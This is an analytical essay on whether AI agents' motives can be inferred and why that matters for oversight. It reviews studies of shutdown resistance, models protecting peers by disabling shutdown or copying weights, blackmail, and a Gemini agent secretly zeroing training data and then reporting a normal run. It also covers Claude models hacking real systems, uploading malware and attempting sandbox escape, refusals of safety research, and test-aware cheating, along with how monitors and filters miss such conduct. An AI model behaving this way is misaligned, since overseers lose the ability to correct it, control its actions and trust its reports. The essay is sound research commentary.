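Asking the agent may not help either. Baines and colleagues questioned the charter model whose behavior was reversed by 164 examples. It knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it. In a reinforcement learning version of the experiment, a model often discussed the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it exactly, and then chose the profitable ship anyway. Jose and Stastny's model also expressed the view its developers wanted, but it generalized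 in a way they did not want.

Some researchers also doubt that such findings extend to far more capable systems. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats emergent misalignment as minor good news. If one bad habit brings others with it, training a model to behave well in one respect might make it better in others. But the page argues that a model's concept of goodness is probably only an approximation, and that a superintelligent system pursuing it single-mindedly would not produce a good outcome. It also argues that having a concept of goodness is different from being driven by it, since current models can switch between characters and the important thing is what determines which character they adopt.

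The experiments give this last point some support. Conditional misalignment is a change of character in response to a cue. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in one test when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about its values depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

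Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, so they are not limited to small models and toy problems. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge having no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A much more capable model might also recognize the tests and give the expected answers about art and transport without having adopted the value behind them.

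## Whether an AI system's motives carry over between situations

Knowing an agent's motive helps to predict its behavior only if the motive lasts. Suppose agent B wants capacity for its own purposes during this month's move but wouldn't in next month's payroll job. Knowing its current motive would then be little help to the company in deciding whether to give it that job. The training experiments showed that a model can apply a learned reason to new subjects, but the researchers had supplied the reason. It is harder to say how far an ordinary deployed model's motives carry over to new situations. The best-studied case is resistance to shutdown, since staying switched on, like holding spare capacity, helps with almost any goal.

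### Why models avoid being switched off

Researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*). They gave each model a series of math problems and a command to run whenever it wanted the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway.

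*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent in o3 and 0 percent in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Even when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2 percent of the time. Models also obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported similar results with a robot. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced its resistance in simulated trials but did not end it.

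Either a wish to survive or a wish to finish the math problems would explain this resistance. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to tell these explanations apart. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar test with a stricter standard, counting it as compliant only if it immediately ran the shutdown command. It did so in 7 percent of 1,000 trials, and in 84 percent when the instructions told it in advance to accept a shutdown. In the remaining trials, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or save its progress.

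Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model that shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and that it should comply by continuing to run the command. It complied every time, and so did o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. All three still complied every time when also told they would be wiped and replaced. They also did so under the original, less clear instructions if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers. A strong wish to survive should have caused some resistance in the last two tests.

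They concluded that unclear instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive did, though they could not rule out a weak preference for survival. Gemini may also have thought it was playing a game. In 89 percent of the trials where it had advance warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they disputed how well clear instructions work, because some of the models they tested still resisted when given a very similar instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found it less effective than the wording they had used, possibly because theirs also included exact directions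 for complying.

Palisade's researchers also pointed out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, so finding one is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Palisade Research concedes in *Help keep AI under human control* that most experiments that produce alarming behavior have a similar weakness, because they show only that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions. Thorstad adds that the shutdown study used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm.

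According to both teams' explanation, these models interfered with their overseers' control to finish a job someone had given them, which makes them more like agent A than agent B.

### Goals from the prompt and goals of the model's own

The DeepMind results started a debate between Nanda and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, about whether it matters that the goal came from the prompt. Nanda thinks it matters a great deal, because a model told to solve math problems has that reason to avoid shutdown only while it has problems left to solve. Developers can also write limits into the same prompt, such as never doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed. Nanda is much more worried about a model that has a goal of its own in every situation, because it might not give up that goal when instructed to.

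Habryka thinks the risk is much the same in both cases. Even if a model had a completely different goal in each session, it could work out every time that resources and survival would help. Suppose the company gives its agent a migration, then a payroll job, then a sales forecast. If Nanda is right, the agent's interest in spare capacity ends with each job, and one well-written limit could cover all three. If Habryka is right, each job gives the agent a new reason to acquire capacity, so an agent without B's motive could still behave like B.

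Habryka and Nanda both expect a direct instruction to allow shutdown to work on today's models, but they disagree about what this shows. Habryka predicts that such an instruction will not prevent harmful steps it doesn't mention, such as reporting the user to the government. He also expects reasoning about resources and survival to influence models more as developers train them on longer tasks. Nanda predicts that general limits will work as long as models take their goals from prompts, and that more capable models will understand those limits better.

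Another participant asked whether telling the models to follow the user's intent would have been enough in Palisade's test. Nanda thought it would not, because a model in such a strange situation could not tell what the user intended. This concession is significant because the company would rely most on a general limit in unusual situations.

Other experiments support parts of both views. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt was the main trigger of scheming, raising the rate to 74–81 percent in four models. This fits Nanda's account of where the goal comes from and Habryka's account of what a model does with it. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study that found earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. The risk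 fell to almost zero without that emphasis.

But in experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had been given no explicit goal and were about to be replaced by a system with the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown more realistically in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted a request to stop, and asked one of seven recent models what to do next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator. In 63,000 tests, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply at most 0.3 percent of the time on any of the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9 percent of the time on one set and 11.7 percent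 on another.

How models respond to different wordings of the request is evidence about their motive. In all three sets, models were most likely to comply when they were told that the task had been canceled and their changes would not be used. In recorded sessions with real developers, models failed to comply in 0.3 percent of responses to this message, compared with 2.7 percent of responses to a plain order to stop. Neither message mentioned terminating the model. Models that want to complete useful work would respond this way, because nobody needs the work once the task is canceled.

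This motive does not explain every failure. On the set where Qwen did worst, 39 percent of noncompliant responses called the request suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. Qwen's behavior may have changed between the sets because its beliefs changed, not its motive. Doubt about the sender can be useful. In an earlier version with no signatures, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23 percent of genuine requests on the same tasks, but it stopped for only one of 32 fake requests hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4 percent of the genuine requests but obeyed 26 of the 32 fake ones.

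### Protecting another model

All the goals in Biyani and colleagues' tests came from the prompt, so their results cannot show whether models also have goals of their own. A study of what its researchers call peer preservation is more relevant. Kahn reports that a team led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, asked models to grade another AI's work or to manage the files containing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the models did the job properly, the other AI would be shut down. The team did not tell the models to protect the other AI, and did not stress the importance of the task.

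All seven tested models protected the other AI at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had worked well together before. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights to a different server in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal.

A drive to complete tasks cannot explain why the models protected their peers, because they did so by doing the assigned task badly or not at all. But this doesn't show that they felt loyalty to other AIs. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, says in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that "peer preservation" describes an outcome without claiming an intrinsic motive. The team's possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of human behavior in the training data, an overly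 broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others.

If models protect other AIs out of loyalty to AIs in particular, they should do less to protect a human. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested this by replacing the AI with an employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This result is good evidence against a special loyalty to AIs. It is consistent with an overly broad concern about harm, but a model playing the part of a supportive coworker might do the same.

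The presence of another AI also changed how models responded to threats to themselves. In Song's study, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when it knew of a peer, compared with 1 percent when it did not. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1 to 43 percent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Anyone who had tested these models only without a peer would have concluded that they almost never protect themselves.

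### One model with several motives

A model may also have several motives that matter to different degrees in different situations. Aditya and Gerson investigated this with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They asked it to improve a fictional company's email seeking money from investors. The fictional company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65 percent of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email.

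The researchers then changed one detail at a time. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35 percent, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 percent only when they removed several possible reasons together, including concerns about the law and harm to investors. The model's explanations were poor evidence of why it acted, because it cited many motives at once and did not cite the ethical one most often.

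The recipient made an even bigger difference. With the same content, the model disclosed the problem in 88 percent of emails to the company's board, 29 percent of those to a reporter, 23 percent of those to a regulator and 11 percent of those to landlords. The rates were higher for recipients with more money at stake in the company, whereas a general wish to expose wrongdoing should have led to higher rates for the reporter and the regulator. Anyone who saw only the emails to the board would have greatly overestimated how often the model would warn others.

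The model could still have had motives despite this variation. Concern about surveillance and concern for people with money at risk would together explain much of the variation. But a long enough list of motives can explain any result after the fact. A fairer test would be to predict the rate for a new recipient, such as a bank that has lent the company money, before running the experiment.

Some motives may exist only within one conversation. In another of Aditya and Gerson's scenarios, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived people mainly to stay consistent with earlier behavior that the researchers had written for it. Aditya and Gerson did not find this in the other models they studied.

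An AI's name can also affect its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in the test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In their account, a different name makes the model less likely to act as the character it learned in safety training and more likely to act like the fictional AIs in its pretraining data. To test this, they trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories were unrelated to the test scenarios.

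If this explanation is right, some motives belong to a character that the model plays, and a different name can bring out a different character, much as certain cues bring out conditional misalignment. A company that renames its agent "MoveBot" may therefore also change the agent's motives.

### The same dispute about people

Philosophers have had a similar argument about human character. Around 2000, Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments from social psychology to argue that traits such as honesty and compassion explain much less of what people do than we usually assume, a view called situationism. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites some of this evidence, including findings that people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If such trivial things affect whether people help, calling someone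 compassionate may not be much use in predicting what they will do. Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character, while Doris accepted narrow traits, such as courage in one kind of situation.

Critics have questioned the experiments and also argued that a trait can include sensitivity to circumstances. The second argument has support from psychology. According to *Change is Hard* (2026), people have stable "behavioral signatures", distinctive patterns in how their behavior varies between situations. For instance, one manager might be polite to superiors and rude to junior staff, while another does the opposite. They could be equally rude on average, but someone who knew them well could predict when each would be rude.

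*Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is what someone does, τ is their stable average level, s(X) is their response to situation X, and ε is noise. Agent A reserves machines during a move and stops when the move ends. A single motive explains both choices, although A looks inconsistent if judged only by its average. A motive, as the working definition uses the term, therefore belongs mainly in s(X). Changes in behavior are evidence against a lasting motive only if the motive fails to predict them.

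*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports research by the psychologist William Fleeson in which stable differences between people typically accounted for 20 to 40 percent of the variation in personality-related behavior. If the figure is 30 percent, and an observer averaged each person's behavior over ten randomly chosen occasions and then over ten more, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.81. But even someone who knew everyone's average exactly could explain only 30 percent of the variation in behavior on a single new occasion.

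An overseer who is about to give an agent unsupervised control of a network is in a similar position. Good average behavior across many ordinary tasks is reassuring, but the overseer needs to know how the agent responds to that kind of opportunity.

Averages matter more for AI models than for individual people, because one model can do thousands of jobs at once. If 10,000 copies of a model each received a request to stop, a noncompliance rate of 0.3 percent would mean about 30 ignored requests.

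### Measuring how stable a disposition is

Researchers have begun to measure directly whether language models behave consistently. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) examined a large collection of real agent runs and found that each model had a distinctive behavioral profile, which stayed stable across tasks and across the software connecting it to its tools. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, including honesty and deference to human oversight. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, except that models scoring higher on self-preservation tended to score lower on alignment overall.

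Petrova and Burden's result compares models with one another, so each model's behavior could still change a lot between situations. Madrid, for example, is warmer than Oslo all year, though both are much colder in January than in July. Their method also measures conduct better than motive. The AI judge and human raters usually gave similar scores, but they often disagreed about which faults justified a low one.

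Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, looked at how each model's preferences changed between contexts. They asked five models to make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed. For example, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life elsewhere depended on what it was writing. These exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

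A similar agent might therefore always prefer that staff keep control of the machines, but accept a much longer delay to preserve that control in one job than in another. Knowing that it cares about both staff control and avoiding delays would not be enough to predict its choice.

Under favorable conditions, motives are easy to identify from behavior. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule told agents in a simple grid world to pursue wealth, safety, exploration or speed. A program identified each agent's motive from its behavior with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, but identified its moral outlook, such as "lawful good", only 34 percent of the time. These agents all used the same small model, and accuracy fell for agents that used a different model in the same roles. Overseers might therefore have to learn separately for each model how each motive appears in behavior.

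The same model can behave differently under different settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The tests included whether the model would turn down resources and access its task did not require, which is the main difference between A and B. When the model reasoned before answering, its behavior looked the same as that of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

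The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text still seemed to hide about half as much of the change as the reasoning did. A company that tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore see behavior that never appeared in its tests. But more reasoning is not always safer. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, it reduced the behavior in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash.

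*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test for a lasting disposition. Researchers would push a system toward different behavior for a while, stop, and see whether its earlier behavior returned in situations that did not repeat the original prompt or reward. They would compare it with a second system whose behavior in earlier tests was identical but had a different cause, such as a prompt instead of training.

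The company could try a version of this by encouraging its agent to reserve machines freely for a week and then withdrawing the encouragement. If the agent had previously held back out of a lasting concern for other teams, it should start holding back again, even in jobs where no one mentions reservations. But B might do the same if it suspected a test. Palisade Research expects this problem to grow as models understand their situation better, because a model could then behave well either out of shared values with its developers or because it knows they are watching.

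## What a safety decision needs to know about motive

The company can decide whether to cancel a reservation, assign the payroll job or retire its agent without a complete account of the agent's motives. Knowing that the agent meant well would not be enough to make these decisions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that Gemini believed would leave the model unable to say it withdrew its consent. Gemini objected, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the data needed for the training method with zeros, so the method had no effect, and reported that the run had gone normally. It admitted this only when the project lead questioned it directly.

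Concern for another model's welfare may be a good motive, but the team still couldn't rely on Gemini's report. Four narrower questions would help overseers more:

- Did the agent know that the step was unwanted?
- Would it do the same elsewhere?
- Would it work around a restriction?
- Would the behavior grow as the agent became more capable?

The table gives likely answers for agents A and B, and for the agent that misread the migration plan.

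| Question | A, which serves the move | B, which wants control | The agent that misread the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it know? | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Would it do the same elsewhere? | Only if the job needed it | Yes, when it had the chance | Only if it made a similar mistake |
| Would it work around a restriction? | Possibly, to meet the deadline | Yes, if it expected to succeed | Probably not, once someone explained the mistake |
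| Would the behavior grow with ability? | Only as far as its jobs required | Yes | No, it should become rarer |

A and B differ most clearly in what they would do in other jobs and with greater ability. They differ less in how they would respond to restrictions. If a limit on machines put the move at risk, A might look for a way around it, much as some models avoided shutdown to finish their math problems. Evidence that an agent doesn't want power is therefore not evidence that it will respect a limit.

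What the agents know depends on what the company has told them. If it had banned unapproved reservations, both would know they were breaking a rule. Without a rule, A could reasonably expect the company to approve, while B has reason to think the company would object to its purpose. Concealment is often the best evidence that an agent knows it is acting against the company's wishes. In the simulation, Gemini reasoned that openly canceling the run would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. Ten other models may have shared Gemini's concern, but they never interfered covertly. Each blocked or changed the experiment in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs and told the team what it had done.

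Greater ability can also make a model more dangerous without changing its motive. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but that the model's skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions.

### When a simple block is enough

The practical reason to investigate motives is that different causes need different remedies. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI company that catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was confused and was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model was trying to subvert oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive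 measures.

The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It distinguishes misalignment from a mistake, in which the system causes harm without realizing it. It lists ten alarming behaviors that turned out to have more benign explanations, to show why investigators should not assume the worst.

Two of the cases involve Claude models that apparently thought someone was trying to trick them. Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers planted false, damaging claims about Anthropic in the real ones. It had taken the claims for an attempt to hijack it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. Models in the Claude 4.5 family refused to help with some safety research, including work on reducing self-preservation. Anthropic later investigated similar cases and found that the model might have suspected a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety training.

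Gemini models sometimes misjudged what they were supposed to do in a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated some tests as puzzles that needed unconventional solutions, or as simulations in which its actions had no consequences. In another study, Gemini models recognized which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it.

In four cases, the wording of the prompt or documents explained much of the behavior:

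- Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool when that tool stopped working. It followed the rule once the instructions covered that possibility.
- DeepSeek R1 read a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to score badly.
- Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86 percent of trials when told to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. Without that instruction, the rate was 18 percent.
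- The resistance to shutdown that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied disappeared when they made the instructions clearer.

The last two cases are about poor judgment. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive steps because it gave more weight to finishing users' tasks than to the risks. Kimi K2 Thinking, another of Moonshot's open models, had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at math. It often put the practice problems into the prompt instead. It stopped doing this when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

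The post's cases were chosen to make a point, so they cannot show how often alarming behavior is benign. Some of the explanations are also not very reassuring. Opus 4.1 still used blackmail in almost a fifth of trials after the researchers removed the instruction. Mythos Preview's drive to finish tasks is the same fault that could lead A to take machines from the payroll system, and a simple filter might not stop a model with that fault.

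### How an investigation works

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, tests a two-step method in six simulated environments. Investigators first read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations, then change the environment to see which explanation makes the right predictions.

One of its cases concerns laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its changes. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by using a workaround. It used a workaround in 13 percent of runs, often writing that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

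The model took fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, which it would be expected to do sometimes if it had mistakenly thought that it should leave them alone. The investigators concluded that the model was being lazy.

The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that its user would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. Kimi never did this, but it might have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them. The investigators therefore found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but did not rule it out. This partial answer is still useful because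 a company can learn from it that the model's work needs the most checking when the job is long and tedious.

Investigators usually can't check whether their conclusions are right. The forensics post proposes testing them on two models that do the same bad thing, one for misaligned reasons and one by mistake. A good investigator's report would incriminate only the first. In a rough version of this test, the task was to repay a friend using the friend's email address. One model had a hidden instruction to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. For the innocent counterpart, the researchers had a model do the ordinary task, then edited its record so that the wrong address appeared throughout.

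Such tests could show how often investigators miss a bad motive or wrongly find one. But this pair is easier to tell apart than A and B, because the innocent model does not know what it is doing, while A and B both reserve machines deliberately. A closer test would use two models that knowingly take the same extra resources, one for the task and the other for later use.

Forensics also depends on capabilities a company may lack. The company must monitor its agents without raising more false alarms than investigators can handle, and it must save enough of each incident to rerun it. If the agent used live websites, an exact replay may be impossible. A capable model might also act only where it had a plausible excuse. According to the post, the method should work on powerful AI systems but not on superintelligent ones.

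Some people object that a developer would keep using a profitable model whatever the investigation found. The post replies that developers have many options short of withdrawing a model, such as monitoring it more strictly, even if that makes it less useful, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power. Concrete evidence of the risk might also lead skeptical managers to take it more seriously.

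### A model that said it was in a simulation

The forensics post treats a model's belief that it is in a simulation as a benign explanation. An investigation Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how hard such an explanation can be to verify. Claude models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models appeared to believe the real targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models said they believed.

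The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to break into a fictional company's system. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

The evidence is mixed on whether the model knew what it was doing. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only about 1 percent of the time. Investigators also replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload. Making the network look more real raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about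 11 to 88 percent. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, with or without the added evidence. It abandoned its original route for uploading the software only when the system told it outright that the target was on the live internet.

Anthropic describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Neither of the forensics post's categories fits well, because the model had enough evidence to realize it might cause harm, but investigators did not find that it was lying about its beliefs.

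Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 responded to restrictions. A reminder to attack only the named targets made the model stop in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent when given three turns earlier. Anthropic also tested a filter from its coding agent, Claude Code, that checks each action before it happens. The filter would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions. After a denial, the model often tried simple variations, but Anthropic thinks the filter would usually have stopped it.

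In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognized was real. It assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company had the same name as its fictional target. In replays, it generally stopped attacking when the filter blocked it, and it was also much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that it lacked permission. A block or a clear instruction would therefore stop Opus 4.7 more reliably than Mythos 5, although Anthropic ran only a limited number of these replays.

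In simulated versions of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 also took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. In other kinds of coding work, it tried to break out of its isolated test environment in 59 percent of runs. But no released Claude model that Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, attacked Hugging Face in a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs.

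These behaviors did not simply grow with ability. Claude Mythos 5.1 has stronger cybersecurity skills, but it took severely harmful actions in 33 percent of the simulated exercises and never tried to break out during the coding tasks. Training is a more likely explanation. Anthropic had removed some tasks from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for accepting that it could not finish, because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers removing them a mistake. In the simulated exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only when they correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

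### Limits that work whatever the motive

An overseer may not need to know an agent's motive if the agent cannot acquire much. Caps, expiry dates and approval requirements restrain A, B, the agent that misread the plan, and an agent that an outsider has taken over. The company can test these limits by trying to break them.

The incidents give this argument considerable support. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that its new monitors, which block in real time any attempt to leave a test environment, reliably caught this behavior.

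Considering an agent's stated reasons can make oversight worse. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But in an incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have caught nothing if the model had not written that it had caused harm. Monitors may therefore need to assess the actions on their own before considering the agent's explanation.

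Limits can fail, which is how the models in these incidents reached the internet. Some jobs also require broad access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

A limit also covers only what its designers thought of. An agent with a cap on machines might collect credentials instead, or ask a colleague to reserve machines for it. If a hundred agents each stay within their own cap and share what they have, the company needs a limit on the total. Evidence about motive can help the company decide which gaps to close first and estimate how hard the agent is likely to look for others.

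### What knowing the motive is worth

A simple calculation shows when that evidence is worth paying for. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an agent seeks power. If it does, giving it wider access will cause $200,000 in harm. Restricting the agent costs $1,000 in lost work and, for now, prevents all the harm.

Without more evidence, allowing the access would lead to an average loss of 0.02 × 200 = 4. The company should therefore restrict every agent, for a loss of 1. If it knew each agent's motive for certain, it could restrict only the power-seekers, for an average loss of 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Perfect knowledge would reduce the average loss by 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

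Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test correctly flags 80 percent of power-seekers and wrongly flags 5 percent of other agents, and the company restricts only the flagged agents.

| Agent and test result | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeker, flagged | 1.6% | 0.016 |
| Power-seeker, missed | 0.4% | 0.800 |
| Other agent, flagged | 4.9% | 0.049 |
| Other agent, cleared | 93.1% | 0 |
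| Total | 100% | 0.865 |

The test reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.865, a gain of 0.135, which is less than a seventh of what perfect knowledge would provide. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from power-seekers the test misses. If it caught fewer than about 77 percent of all power-seekers, the company would do better to ignore it and restrict every agent. A power-seeker that recognized even a few of the tests could make them worthless.

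Motive matters much less when restricting an agent does little harm. If the loss from restricting an agent is only 0.01, even perfect knowledge of motive would save less than 0.01 per agent compared with restricting all of them. The imperfect test would have no value, because an agent that passed it would still have about a 0.4 percent chance of being a power-seeker. The expected harm from leaving that agent unrestricted would be about 0.86, so the company should restrict it anyway.

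This result changes if power-seekers can get around the restriction. Suppose they do so half the time, and the only certain remedy is to retire the agent, at a cost of 10. Restricting every agent then costs 1 per agent and leaves an expected harm of 2, for a total of 3. With perfect knowledge, the company would retire only the power-seekers, at an average cost of 0.2 per agent, so the knowledge is worth 2.8. Even if the restriction cost only 0.01, perfect knowledge would still be worth 1.81. The company should therefore ask how likely the agent is to get around a restriction before choosing that restriction for its low cost.

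### What developers and regulators do now

Anthropic's formal definition of misalignment applies to a model's internal computations. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 report calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. The computation need not be observable, and honest mistakes do not count. By this definition, the computation behind B's reservation could be misaligned and the one behind A's not, even though the two reservations look the same.

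However, the assessment depends heavily on conduct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so serious misalignment would probably show up in what they do or write. It concedes that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz thinks the report concentrates too much on intentional harm, since most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental. He also questions its distinction between pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because a model might be misaligned whenever it is confident nobody is testing it.

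In its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing its uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Outsiders have had limited ability to check such judgments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their METR *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it requested no redactions.

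Developers still find it hard to tell whether a model would behave the same way outside a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated alignment tests, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

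A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. This cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a company that saw only the 7 percent figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 might cheat in real use.

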